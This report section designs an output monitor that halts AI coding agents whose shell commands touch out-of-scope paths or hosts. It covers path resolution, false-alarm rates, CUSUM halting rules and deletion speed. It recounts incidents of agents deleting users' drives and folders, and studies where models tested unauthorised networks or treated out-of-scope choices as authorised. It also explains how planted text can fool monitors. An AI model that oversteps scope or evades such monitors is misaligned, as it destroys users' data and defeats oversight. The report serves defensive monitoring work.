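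## Recognising an out-of-scope path or host in text

The read loop hands each line to a `match` function, which could work as follows:

```
match(line):
    for each candidate path in line:
        full = resolve(path, the command's working directory)
        if full lies under no permitted directory:
            outcome = changed, refused or only mentioned
            pass full and outcome to the halting rule
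```

### Extracting candidate paths

Some tools print paths in a format that is easy to extract. The common Linux version of `rm` puts quotation marks around a path, so the monitor can take whatever is between them. Windows' `rmdir` prints the bare path, then a hyphen with a space on each side, then the reason for the failure. Other tools mark neither end of the path, so the monitor can misread a path that contains spaces. A pattern that stops at the first space would shorten `/home/ana/demo old/notes.txt` to `/home/ana/demo`, which is in scope although the real file is not. The monitor could instead try each possible ending and keep the longest one whose parent folder exists.

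Code editors face a similar task when they turn paths in terminal output into links. Visual Studio Code's *Terminal Basics* explains that the editor creates a file link only after verifying that the file exists. For other text, it uses "low confidence" links that search the workspace for a word. Two levels of confidence would also suit an output monitor, but an existence check would discard one of the most important lines, `removed '/usr/bin/awk'`, because the file has just been deleted.

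Speed is not much of an obstacle to finding paths in output. *terminal*, a change to the code editor Zed, lets users supply their own regular expressions (text patterns) for finding paths. In the developer's benchmarks, searching one line took 7 to 13 microseconds. At the slower rate, searching the roughly one thousand lines from the June Cursor incident would take about 13 milliseconds. The change also fixed the editor's handling of paths that contain emoji or Unicode punctuation.

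### Resolving each path to one full form

Programs usually print a path as they received it. If a command runs `rm -rf ../old` from `/home/ana/demo/src`, the paths in its errors begin with `../old`, and the monitor has to combine that with the working directory to get `/home/ana/demo/old`. The harness can supply the directory where the command started, but a command such as `cd build && rm -rf ../cache` changes directory partway through. On Linux, a supervisor can look up a process's current directory in the `/proc` file system, but only until the process exits.

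Windows paths take more forms. According to Microsoft's *File path formats on Windows systems*, a path that begins with a single backslash belongs to the drive of the current directory. All three Cursor deletions printed paths of this kind. In July the agent was working on drive D, so `\Program Files\cursor` meant `D:\Program Files\cursor`, not the usual folder on C. Windows also ignores letter case when it compares names. The July record has the same folder under `d:\` in the command and `D:\` in the working directory, so a case-sensitive comparison would treat them as different folders. Microsoft lists six ways to write the path of one test file, including `\\127.0.0.1\c$\temp\test-file.txt`, which reaches drive C through the machine's own network address.

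Another complication is that Windows can give a file or folder a second, short name to support old programs. Microsoft (2008) gives `C:\PROGRA~1` and `C:\Program Files` as two names for one directory. The function in Microsoft's *GetLongPathNameW function (fileapi.h)* converts short names to long ones. A monitor shouldn't use it only on paths that contain a tilde, because some file systems create short names without one.

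The same file can also have different paths in different environments. Windows Subsystem for Linux, which runs Linux inside Windows, normally mounts drive C at `/mnt/c`, so `/mnt/c/Users/ana` and `C:\Users\ana` are the same folder. A list of system directories written only for Linux would probably leave out `/mnt/c/Windows`.

Paths are harder to judge when a command runs in a container, because the container has its own file system but some of its folders may be folders on the host. For example, `/app` might be the user's project while `/usr/bin` is a disposable copy. A supervisor outside the container has to detect that the command ran in one, and it needs a list of the folders shared with the host to tell the two kinds apart. Commands sent to another machine through `ssh` raise the same problem, since the paths they print belong to that machine.

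### Links and deleted files

Suppose `/home/ana/demo/data` is a symbolic link to `/srv/shared`. The command `rm -rf data/old` then deletes `/srv/shared/old`, but any path it prints begins with `data/old` and looks in scope. Windows junctions, which are links between folders, have the same effect. The page for cc-safe-setup, a set of safety hooks, reports that Claude Code followed one from a project subfolder to a user's home directory and deleted that directory.

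On Linux, the library function `realpath` follows every link and removes `..` and extra slashes. It must work from left to right. With the link above, `data/../notes` means `/srv/notes`, but a program that just deleted `data/..` from the text would get `/home/ana/demo/notes`.

Deletion is an exception because `rm` removes a link without touching its target. If the monitor followed the link in `removed '/home/ana/demo/data'`, it would wrongly conclude that the command had deleted `/srv/shared`. For deletions, it should resolve the folder that contains the item, then add the item's name unchanged. For a command that writes to a file, it should generally also follow a link at the end of the path.

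A path can fail to resolve after its file is deleted. The manual page *realpath(3)* lists a missing file as an error, although the GNU version of the function can return the part of the path where it stopped. The Windows function for expanding short names also fails if the file is gone.

*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) describes a program that checks every file request from a coding agent before carrying it out. If part of a path is missing, the program follows links in the part that exists and adds the missing names as plain text, but it rejects the path if the missing part contains `..`. An output monitor could handle a deleted file the same way, provided that the links leading to it still exist. However, the command may delete those links too. For example, `rm -rf data/* data` empties the shared folder and then removes the link, so a monitor that reads the output slightly late can't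 find out where `data` led. The supervisor could avoid this by listing the links in the workspace before the command starts, though this would take some time on a large project.

A hard link gives a file a second name, equivalent to the first, and path resolution doesn't reveal it. Microsoft points out that the two names can be unrelated and in different directories. Deleting one name leaves the file available under the other, so the greater danger is a command that overwrites the contents. Commey's program requires approval before an agent reads any file with more than one hard link, because it can't determine the other names. An output monitor could also get a file's hard-link count from the operating system, but only while the file exists.

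### The scope test

A path is out of scope if its resolved form is neither a permitted directory nor anywhere inside one. This comparison uses the resolved forms of the permitted directories too.

The monitor also needs to resolve the permitted directories. On macOS, `/tmp` is a link to `/private/tmp`, so a monitor that resolved only the printed paths would treat every file in a permitted `/tmp` as out of scope.

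Checking whether a path starts with the same characters as a permitted directory fails when two folders have similar names. If the permitted directory is `/work/app`, the path `/work/app2/config` passes because its first nine characters match. Projects often have neighbouring folders with names like `app2`, `app-old` or `app-backup`, so the check could easily miss a deletion outside the permitted directory.

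Agent software has contained this mistake at least twice. Versions of Claude Code before 0.2.111 checked whether a file was in the working directory by comparing leading characters, according to a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE, *CVE-2025-54794*, 2025). A file server for the Model Context Protocol had the same error (OSV, *CVE-2025-53110*, 2025). On that server, for example, permission for a folder named `allow_dir` also gave access to `allow_dir_sensitive_credentials` (Cyber Security News, *Anthropic’s MCP Server Vulnerability*).

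One flaw let links inside a permitted directory lead the file server to files outside it (OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025)), and another let Claude Code read a file that the user had explicitly denied if it had access to a link to that file (OSV's *GHSA-66m2-gx93-v996* (2025)). All four flaws were in checks that decide whether to allow access, but an output monitor makes the same comparison and can fail in the same ways.

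The monitor can avoid confusing similar names by comparing whole folder names. Python's `is_relative_to` does this by testing whether the directory equals the path or is one of its parents. Gale (2024), in *Explain that `PurePath.is_relative_to()` is purely lexical*, warns that the method compares only text, without consulting the file system or treating `..` specially. It would place `/work/app/../secrets` under `/work/app`, so the monitor has to resolve the path first.

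### Two error lines, step by step

The Linux line below is an illustration, because Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes the "Permission denied" messages from October 2025 without quoting a full line. The scope for the Linux line is `/home/ana/demo`, as in the earlier example. The Windows line comes from *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, in which the agent's task was to move a folder from the desktop to drive D.

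| Step | Linux | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Line | `rm: cannot remove '/etc/hosts': Permission denied` | `\PROGRA~1\CMAKE_~1\share\cmake-3.31\Modules\Compiler\XL-C.cmake - 拒绝访问。` |
| Extract | The text between the quotation marks | The text before the last hyphen that has a space on each side |
| Resolve | Already a full path, with no links | Add `C:`, then expand `PROGRA~1` to `Program Files` and look up `CMAKE_~1` |
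| Compare | Not under `/home/ana/demo` | Not under the desktop folder or its new location |
| Outcome | Deletion refused | Deletion refused |

The monitor can't work out the long name behind `CMAKE_~1` from the text alone, so it would have to look it up in Windows. It could do so here because the refusal left the file in place. The file was clearly out of scope anyway, since the desktop folder was under `C:\Users`. Short names matter more when the output uses one for a file inside a permitted folder, because the monitor could then mistake it for a file outside.

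A refusal is strong evidence even though that particular file survived. A line that only mentions a system path is much weaker.

A monitor that searched for the English phrase "access denied" would miss the Chinese equivalent in the Windows line. On Linux, setting `LC_MESSAGES=C` for a command usually produces English messages. Windows and Linux can also supply the wording of a standard error in the user's language, so the monitor could look up "access denied" when it starts. A quiet `rmdir` prints only its failures, so the monitor hardly needs the wording for that command.

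### System list, workspace or declared target

To recognise an out-of-scope path, a supervisor needs a set of permitted directories or, failing that, a set of forbidden ones. It can get these from a fixed list of system directories, the workspace the user opened, or the declared target of the current command.

| Reference | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| System list | Operating system and program folders | Personal files, other projects and anything else not on the list |
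| Workspace | Anything outside the project | The wrong folder inside the project |
| Declared target | Anything but the intended file or folder | Mistakes in the stated target itself, and commands without a clear target |

A fixed list is the simplest to set up because it needs no knowledge of the task. It would have caught the October 2025 deletion from its first error about `/boot` or `/etc`. In July, *[Windows] Agent Shell* recorded errors for `\System Volume Information`, a folder that Windows keeps on each drive, so a list that included that name would have worked too. But an entry for `C:\Program Files` would not have matched `D:\Program Files\cursor`, and few people would think to list `\CursorData`, which also appeared in the errors. In May, the list would have needed `\inetpub`. Personal folders are a larger gap because they aren't system directories. In *Critical incident*, a Cursor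 agent left the repository and deleted the user's Documents folder.

A workspace boundary covers that case. Cursor already has one, called External-File Protection, but its staff said in reply to the report that it limits only the tools for editing and writing files, not terminal commands. A monitor could extend the boundary to commands, but it would also have to permit temporary folders and the caches that package managers keep outside the workspace.

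The workspace offers no protection against mistakes inside it, so much depends on which folder the user opened. The other repositories in the July errors were under `\Cursor_Projects` and outside the workspace, but they would have been inside it if the user had opened `D:\Cursor_Projects` instead of one project.

For deletions, the declared target is the best reference for judging whether a path is in scope. In the July incident, the target was a single temporary folder, so an error about any other project would have shown that the command had gone wrong.

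It is hard to get the declared target from a source that doesn't share the command's mistake. The Cursor commands contained the right path and the shells corrupted it, so a supervisor could have read the target from the command text. But in the `$SCRATCH/usr/bin` example, a supervisor that expanded the empty variable would get `/usr/bin` as the target, and the output would match it. The command `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/` includes the home directory, so its text would also give the wrong target. A harness could reduce this problem by requiring the model to give the intended target as a full path in a separate field, before the shell interprets anything. The model could still name the wrong folder, but an empty variable or a misplaced quotation mark would no longer change the declared target.

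Many commands have no useful declared target. An installer or a test suite, for example, can legitimately change files in dozens of places. The supervisor should probably check paths against the declared target for deletions and moves, the workspace for other commands that change files, and the system list when it doesn't know the scope.

### Choosing a matching method

Regular expressions are a good general tool for extracting paths because they match a path by its form, so its name doesn't have to be known in advance. But they can't reliably distinguish a path that the command changed from one that it only mentioned.

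The Aho-Corasick algorithm can search for all the names on a fixed list in one pass through the text. It first merges the names into a tree, in which names with the same beginning share a branch. It then reads the text one character at a time. When the next character doesn't fit the current branch, the algorithm follows a stored link to the place in the tree that matches the longest ending of the text so far that could begin another name. It therefore never rereads the text, and search time depends on the length of the text and the number of matches, however long the list is.

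Searching the output for listed names works for system paths or forbidden hosts, but not for checking whether a path is outside the workspace, because nobody can list every path outside a folder. It can also match a listed name inside an in-scope path. For example, `/home/ana/demo/scratch/usr/bin/awk` is in scope but contains `/usr/bin`, so the monitor would still have to extract the full path before classifying it.

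A message parser is a small piece of code that parses the output of one tool. For `rm`, it can extract both the path and the outcome from a line of output, which makes it the most accurate of these methods when the output is in a format it supports. But someone has to write a parser for each tool and keep it up to date. Most of the reported deletions used `rm` or `rmdir`, so a few parsers would cover many cases, and regular expressions could handle the rest.

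Some lines contain no path that a program could extract. For example, "Cleaned 14 stale folders in the shared cache" might describe routine maintenance or a serious mistake. A language model could judge such a line if it also received the command and the scope. However, the model would be slower than the fixed methods, and the output might include text from untrusted files written to mislead it. It therefore makes sense to send the model only the lines that the fixed methods can't settle, and not to let it override a clear match.

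The closest measured system with this division of labour, *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026), checks an agent's planned tool calls before they run. It uses nine fixed rules and an inspector that searches the arguments for things such as sensitive paths. A small statistical model then helps to choose between blocking the plan and asking the user. The inspector raised the F1 score for detecting access to sensitive data from 0.273 to 1.000. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect. The whole check took a median of 0.205 milliseconds.

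These results show that fixed inspection can be fast and can add a lot to general rules. But the perfect score comes from artificial cases generated from nine templates, and the inspector received arguments that were already labelled, which a command's output is not. On AgentHarm, a separate benchmark in which harmful and harmless requests often use the same tools, the F1 score was only 0.591.

### Hosts and addresses

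In a security test, the scope is the set of machines the client has agreed to let the tester attack. The supervisor can extract host names and addresses from the output and check them against that set, much as it checks paths.

Address ranges are the easiest kind of scope to check. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) reproduces a prompt for testing a university's networks. The prompt lists twelve ranges and forbids any address outside them. Each range ends in a number that gives how many of an address's 32 bits are fixed. In a `/24` range, the first 24 bits are fixed and the other eight can vary, giving 256 addresses. The supervisor checks a printed address by comparing its fixed bits with those of the range. Comparing the addresses as text would repeat the `/work/app2` mistake, because `10.0.1.50` begins with `10.0.1.5`.

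A monitor should compare domain names from the right, one whole label at a time, so that `shop.example.com` matches `example.com` but `notexample.com` does not. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) converts an engagement letter's permission to test all subdomains of `example.com` into a check on the destination's address and port. This gives the monitor something exact to compare, but many websites can share one address. A monitor that checks only addresses could approve an attack on a stranger's site, so it should also check the name whenever the output contains it.

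An agent may also follow a redirect or a domain lookup from a permitted host to one that is out of scope. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) notes this risk and proposes checking each newly discovered host. In one of its examples, every subdomain is permitted except `staging.example.com`, and the agent finds `internal-staging.example.com`. A comparison of whole labels would permit the new host, but the client may well have meant to exclude it. The paper proposes referring such cases to a person. A kill switch that acts alone would have to stop the command, or at least hold the next one, until someone clarified the scope.

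As with files, the monitor has to distinguish contacting a host from mentioning one. A domain lookup can list dozens of out-of-scope hosts without contacting any of them. The web client `curl` prints the address it connects to if the command includes `-v`, but with `-s` it may print only the page it receives. The output might then never identify the host, and monitoring the network connection would give better evidence.

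A request to a permitted host can still be out of scope. In an example from *ScopeJudge* (2026), the rules allow an agent to read certain support tickets but not to change who owns them. The agent proposes a request to a permitted server that would reassign a ticket. A host check would allow this request, and the paper argues that nobody could have anticipated the problem in a list of permitted web addresses. It instead uses a language model to judge the request before it runs.

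The list of permitted hosts should be outside the agent's control, because agents can reinterpret the scope as they work. *Beyond Automation* (2026) describes human security testers working with language models. One model received two authorised subnets, discovered a third and tested it without being asked. Another proposed an out-of-scope network as one of several options, and when the tester chose it, the model treated the choice as authorisation. It continued even after identifying the network as outside the original scope.

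Models also differ greatly in how well they keep to a scope. In *ScopeBench*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) designed 30 security tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking the stated scope. Claude Opus 4.8 kept to the scope 35.6 percentage points more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6, although it was also the more capable attacker when there was no scope. Completing a task proved that the agent had broken the scope. For the other runs, the researchers used a model to estimate whether any call had gone out of scope, so they did not rely on a fixed list to recognise every violation, even in a purpose-built test.

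## False alarms and the rule for halting

If an output monitor halted every command that printed an out-of-scope path, agents could hardly work. Programs constantly print the paths of system files that they only read, and runaway commands are very rare. The halting rule must therefore require more evidence than an out-of-scope path in the output.

### A mention is not an action

A path in the output shows only that some program printed it. When a Python test fails, for example, it prints a stack trace, which is the list of function calls that led to the error. The trace often includes lines like this:

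`File "/usr/lib/python3.12/json/decoder.py", line 355, in raw_decode`

Python's output can name a file outside the project that Python only read. Compilers name system headers under `/usr/include` in their warnings, and a search or directory listing can print thousands of system paths because the agent asked for them. Agents also read documents through the shell, so an installation guide can put `rm -rf /usr/local/go` into the output of a harmless `cat`. A saved log of an earlier wrong deletion is the hardest case, because its text is identical to the output of a deletion in progress.

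Error messages can cause false alarms too. The command `grep -r TODO /` searches the whole file system and prints "Permission denied" for files that the account can't read, but it deletes nothing. Such searches cause false alarms even in monitors that ignore printed text. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) tested one that tracks a command's requests to the operating system. When a search like this opened files marked as secret, the monitor treated the agent as having read the secrets and blocked its later actions. Reads of secret or sensitive files caused 17 of the monitor's 74 false alarms.

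A command may also legitimately change files outside the project. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, which studies 290 public reports of agents misusing files, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) point out that package managers write to global directories and users work across several folders. Another 50 of the 74 false alarms in the *Tether* tests came from edits to protected files such as `/etc/passwd`, some made during package installation. The tasks had not requested those edits, and Sistla and colleagues think the monitor was right to flag them. Whether such a halt counts as a false alarm depends on how the user defines the scope.

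*FP* (short for "false positive"), a post on the forum of the security company Rapid7, describes a false alarm of this kind, though the rule matched the command's text, not its output. The high-priority rule flags wildcards that disguise the name of a PowerShell command. It fired when Claude Code checked which versions of Python were installed, because the check contained `python*`. The user added an exception for any command containing `claude-pwd-ps-`, part of the name of a temporary file that Claude Code creates. That stopped the alarms, but no other command containing that string would trigger the rule either.

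### Text that someone else wrote

A web page or a file in a downloaded project could contain the line `rm: cannot remove '/usr/bin/awk': Permission denied`. If the agent runs a command that displays this line, a monitor that checks only the text will halt the command. The halt deletes nothing, but an attacker could use it to interrupt the agent's work, and a user who sees enough false alarms may switch the monitor off.

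Harmless documents can also trigger text scanners. *SkillGate* (2026) reports tests on 1,500 benign skill files, which contain instructions for coding agents. Two existing scanners falsely flagged 50.4% and 17.4% of the files, while the paper's own detector flagged 1.13%. These tools detect malicious instructions, so the rates don't apply to path matching, but they show how often ordinary technical writing resembles the text a scanner is designed to detect.

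Planted text can also hide a problem. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, checked recorded agent runs against formal rules, some of which tested where a value, such as a payee, had come from. One planted line defeated a simple version of this test in 94–99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The researchers fixed this by accepting the value only from the lookup that should have produced it. Similarly, an output monitor could accept a deletion message only while a command that deletes files is running.

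In Claude Code's auto mode, a model approves or blocks tool calls in place of the user. Auto mode withholds tool output from this model so that hostile text in the output can't influence it. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, tool output is where hostile text enters. An output monitor can't take the same precaution because it has to read the output, but it can at least ensure that no line of output cancels an alarm.

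### The base-rate calculation

Suppose the agents on a large service run 500,000 commands a day, and one command in a million is out of scope. Suppose also that the monitor catches 95% of those and falsely halts 0.1% of the others. All of these numbers are assumptions.

| | Calculation | Halts per day |
|---|---|---|
| True | 500,000 × 0.000001 × 0.95 | About 0.5 |
| False | 500,000 × 0.001 | About 500 |

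Only about one halt in 1,050 stops a runaway command. Catching every runaway command would hardly change that ratio. For half of the halts to be justified, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million commands.

People often judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and ignore how rare the event is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Sistla and colleagues expect most of an agent monitor's blocks to stop harmless actions, because real attacks are rare.

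A single user who runs 500 commands a day would have a false halt every two days and a true one about every six years. That user would soon assume that every halt is a mistake. The monitor could still be worthwhile. If each false halt takes two minutes to deal with, six years of them would take about 35 hours. Many people would accept that to save a drive full of work, but they would be less willing if each false halt ruined an overnight job.

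Spending five minutes reviewing each of the service's halts would take about 42 hours of work a day. But the service could group the halts by program and message, then fix the most common causes. A single user has too few halts to find those patterns.

False alarms also accumulate over a long run. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per command, a run of 300 commands has a 26% chance of at least one false halt, if the alarms are independent.

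### Asking for more than a path

Halting only commands that delete, move or overwrite files can reduce false alarms. If one command in 100 does this and the false-alarm rate among them is still 0.1%, the service's false halts fall from 500 a day to five. About one halt in 12 would then be real, if the monitor detects every dangerous command.

That condition is hard to meet. Zhong and colleagues list `rm`, `unlink`, `find -delete` and Python's `os.remove` as ways to delete a file, and say there are countless others. A script's name may reveal nothing about what it deletes.

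The monitor could instead require a deletion message beside the path, such as "removed" or "cannot remove". A parser for `rm` would then ignore stack traces, and it would ignore the "Permission denied" lines from `grep` because they have a different form. The table shows how each condition would treat some invented cases:

| Output | Any out-of-scope path | Destructive command | Deletion message beside the path |
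|---|---|---|---|
| Stack trace from a failed test | Halt | No halt | No halt |
| Old deletion log shown with `cat` | Halt | No halt | Halt |
| Compiler warnings about `/usr/include` after `rm -rf build && make` | Halt | Halt | No halt |
| `rm` refused in `/usr/bin` | Halt | Halt | Halt |
| `python cleanup.py` prints "deleted" beside a personal file | Halt | No halt | Halt |

Requiring both a destructive command and a deletion message gives the right result in the first four cases but misses the script in the last one. A supervisor could treat such a case as weaker evidence and respond less drastically, for example by freezing the process instead of killing it.

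The plan checker *NEXUS* has graded responses of this kind. It can block a plan, ask the user to confirm it, or return it for revision. Hossain and colleagues found that it allowed 99% of the harmless plans in a test on artificial cases.

### Adding up the evidence line by line

A monitor can also wait for several suspicious lines. A fixed count is the simplest rule, but over a long enough run, scattered mentions would reach any count. The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, avoids this by lowering the score after each ordinary line:

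```
score = 0
for each line:
    score = max(0, score + ln(P(line if runaway) / P(line if normal)))
    if score >= threshold: halt
```

The amount each line adds to the score is the log-likelihood ratio, the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the line is to come from a runaway command than from a normal one. It is positive for suspicious lines and negative for ordinary ones. The score can't fall below zero, so a long harmless stretch doesn't push it far down and delay a later halt. When each observation is a yes or a no, the rule is the Bernoulli CUSUM, which *Many Steps into One* (2026) traces to work by Reynolds and Stoumbos in 1999.

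Suppose out-of-scope paths appear in 1% of normal lines and 90% of runaway lines. A line with such a path, or a hit, adds ln(0.90 / 0.01), about 4.5. A line without one adds ln(0.10 / 0.99), about −2.3. With a threshold of 13.8, three hits in a row give 13.5 and fall just short, so the fourth triggers the halt. One ordinary line among the hits delays it by one line:

| Line | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
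| Out-of-scope path? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Score | 4.5 | 9.0 | 6.7 | 11.2 | 15.7 |

The threshold comes from a standard result, which *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses to decide when a model should stop reasoning. If the threshold is the natural logarithm of some number, the average wait for a false alarm is at least that many observations. The natural logarithm of one million is about 13.8, so a threshold of 13.8 should produce false alarms at least a million lines apart on average. The bound is cautious in this example, since the average would be nearer 25 million if the lines were independent. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but lets the command do more damage before the monitor halts it.

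Adding up evidence can work well on streamed text. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) uses a trained version of the rule to detect where a language model starts to make things up in its output. In the cases it caught, the rule took 11 to 13 tokens (words or parts of words) to detect the change, compared with 31 for a simple detector that scored each token separately and had the same false-alarm rate.

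The rule can falsely halt commands because lines of command output are not independent. A harmless search of `/usr/include` may print 2,000 system paths in a row, and the monitor would halt it at the fourth. A million normal lines contain 10,000 hits at the assumed rate of 1%. If those hits came from five such searches, the monitor would halt all five. Raising the threshold doesn't help much, because it would have to be above 9,000 to let 2,000 hits pass, and the June Cursor deletion, with roughly a thousand lines of errors, would never have reached it.

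*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that when data are dependent, it is better to look for a change in how likely each observation is given the earlier ones. After a search has returned ten system paths, an eleventh is unsurprising and should add almost no evidence.

A simpler version sets the probabilities separately for each program. If `grep` prints out-of-scope paths in 90% of its lines during a normal system search, a hit adds ln(0.90 / 0.90), which is zero. If a normal `rm` prints them in 0.001% of its lines, each hit adds 11.4, so the second triggers the halt. The monitor's developer would need recorded output from ordinary commands to estimate these rates.

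The score also depends on the assumed 90%. With the original numbers, it tends to fall if fewer than about a third of a runaway command's lines contain an out-of-scope path. This could happen if a script printed several progress messages for every error. *Many Steps into One* cites earlier work noting that if the assumed probabilities are wrong, detection can take longer than the usual wait for a false alarm.

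### Measured rates in related monitors

Several tests from 2026 measured false alarms in other agent monitors. None of these monitors reads a command's output while the command runs, so their rates are only a rough guide.

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a program that searches tool calls for dangerous text patterns before they run. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) applies the cumulative-sum rule to measurements from each step of an agent's run, such as how far the step departs from a prediction based on healthy runs.

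| Test | Harmless sample | False alarms | Harmful or failed cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sistla and colleagues, system-call monitor | 218 runs; 1,372 runs | 2.3%; 5.0% | 100%; 100% |
| Sistla and colleagues, auto mode on the same runs | 218 runs; 1,372 runs | 35.3%; 5.7% | 86.9%; 97.9% |
| Anthropic, auto mode | 10,000 tool calls | 0.4% | 83% of 52 |
| Yuan and colleagues, text patterns | 500 tool calls | 1.2% | 48 of 48 |
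| Kekatos and colleagues, five general rules | 123 runs | 29.3% | 70.1% of 1,931 |
| Dubey, cumulative sum | 63 runs | 17% | 54% |

One of the two results for auto mode counts calls and the other counts whole runs, which may explain why they seem to conflict. At 0.4% per call, a run of 100 independent calls would have a 33% chance of at least one false alarm. The tests also used different tasks and different models as the judge.

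Even a false-alarm rate of 0.4% is four times the rate assumed in the base-rate calculation, and would mean about 2,000 false halts a day on that service. Anthropic reached 0.4% in two stages. A fast filter falsely flagged 8.5% of calls and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones. A slower review of the flagged calls cut the false-alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous calls missed to 17%.

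When Sistla and colleagues gave auto mode their own policy and told it which resources each task permitted, its false alarms fell from 9.7% to 3.5% of runs overall, but it also caught slightly fewer attacks (89.2% instead of 91.6%). Their own monitor's low rates may be optimistic because they refined its policy by testing drafts on the benchmark runs.

General rules about risky actions did much worse. The five that Kekatos and colleagues tested require approval before actions such as deletions and payments. The recorded runs contained no approvals, so the rules fired on every such action, including in 79.2% of harmless banking runs. The researchers don't consider this usable for blocking. All six false alarms in the *AEGIS* test also came from ordinary actions, in this case database queries with an "or" condition that looked like an attack.

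Dubey's results are the closest test of the cumulative-sum rule on real agents and show how much it depends on the data used to set the threshold. In another set of runs, with a setting that makes a model's output more varied, the monitor falsely flagged 36% of healthy runs. When Dubey set the threshold on runs of one model and applied it to another, the monitor falsely flagged 75%. Fixed checks, such as recomputing a total from the tool results, raised no false alarms in the 63 healthy runs and caught 60% of the failures. These results favour comparing output exactly with the declared target wherever possible and using the cumulative sum only for doubtful lines.

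### Approval fatigue

Asking a person about every doubtful case doesn't work well either, because people stop reading prompts that are nearly always harmless. In the discussion under *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, Cursor's staff recommended the "Ask Every Time" setting, which requires confirmation for each shell command. They then agreed with a commenter's objection that confirming would become muscle memory, and that a prompt protects people only if it is rare enough for them to read it.

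Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so this figure doesn't prove that users are careless. A controlled study with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence of how carefully users check prompts. One prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

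The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that auto mode is better. Part of the decline could also be because people who approve quickly get through more prompts. Still, a catch rate this low gives little reason to rely on confirmation.

Code review shows a similar pattern. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people of code written by agents. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period in the same projects. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes from a model of reviewer fatigue that sending more actions to a person can make an agent less safe, though it did not test this on real reviewers.

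Too many prompts also lead users to remove the protection. User review was a factor in 105 of the 290 misuse reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, and in 80 of those the user had switched to automatic approval. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with `python`.

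Anthropic and OpenAI now send most refusals back to the agent instead of the user. In Anthropic's auto mode, the model receives the reason and can try a safer approach. The user has to step in only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic says a false alarm therefore leads to only one retry. In OpenAI's example, 720 of 10,000 Codex actions went to a reviewing model. The reviewing model refused seven, and the agent found another way to continue after four of those refusals. Some of the seven refusals were presumably correct, so these figures don't give a false-alarm rate.

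Auto mode and Codex's reviewer refuse an action before it starts, so a mistaken refusal leaves the files unchanged. But if an output-monitored kill switch halts a command by mistake, it can leave a package half installed or a file half written, and running the command again may not repair it. The kill switch therefore needs either a lower false-alarm rate than those checks or a first response that lets the command resume.

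## Delay and the damage done before the stop

While a halting rule waits for more evidence, the command keeps deleting. If the damage comes at a steady rate, the loss is easy to estimate:

files lost ≈ files deleted per second × detection delay in seconds

Two incidents give usable deletion rates. The July Cursor deletion averaged about 5,150 files a second (210,201 in 40.8 seconds). In a since-deleted Reddit post, which TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* covered in September 2026, a developer wrote that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, or about 470 a second.

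| Detection delay | Files lost at 5,150 a second | Files lost at 470 a second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 515 | 47 |
| 1 second | 5,150 | 470 |
| 5 seconds | 25,700 | 2,340 |

These rates are averages over a whole run, and the actual rate varies during it. In the September case, the agent also deleted about 7,300 files it was supposed to delete, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026). If it deleted those first, it did no harm for about the first 13 seconds, then deleted live files at about 540 a second.

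The method of deletion matters even more. In a test by MooseFS (2025), which makes distributed storage software, `rm -rf` deleted 34 million empty files in just over four hours, or about 2,300 a second. A program that used the standard function in the Go language was on course to take 20 days, or about 20 files a second, because it reread the directory after every 1,024 deletions. A third method, based on the storage system's snapshots, deleted the same files in under 30 seconds. At that speed, a one-second delay would allow more than a million deletions.

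A file count is a poor measure of value, since 500 files could be a disposable cache or someone's thesis. A halt saves only the files that the command hasn't reached. Cursor's staff warned the July user in *[Windows] Agent Shell* that undelete tools rarely help on a solid-state drive. The operating system sends the drive a command called TRIM, which identifies the free blocks, and the drive usually clears them.

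### Where the time goes

The detection delay has six parts. The last two rows are estimates, because nobody seems to have published measurements for agent harnesses. They assume the supervisor runs on the same machine as the command.

| Part | Typical size |
|---|---|
| Waiting for the first printed evidence | From almost nothing to many seconds |
| Buffering | Almost nothing for errors, up to a few tenths of a second for reports of success |
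| Matching a line | Well under a millisecond |
| Deciding | Under a millisecond for a fixed rule, up to several seconds for a large language model |
| Delivering the stop | Probably a few milliseconds at most |
| Death of the process | Usually milliseconds, but longer if the process is waiting for a disk |

With a fixed rule, the wait for the first evidence of an out-of-scope target is usually the largest part of the delay. A quiet `rmdir` can delete thousands of files before it reaches one it can't delete and prints an error.

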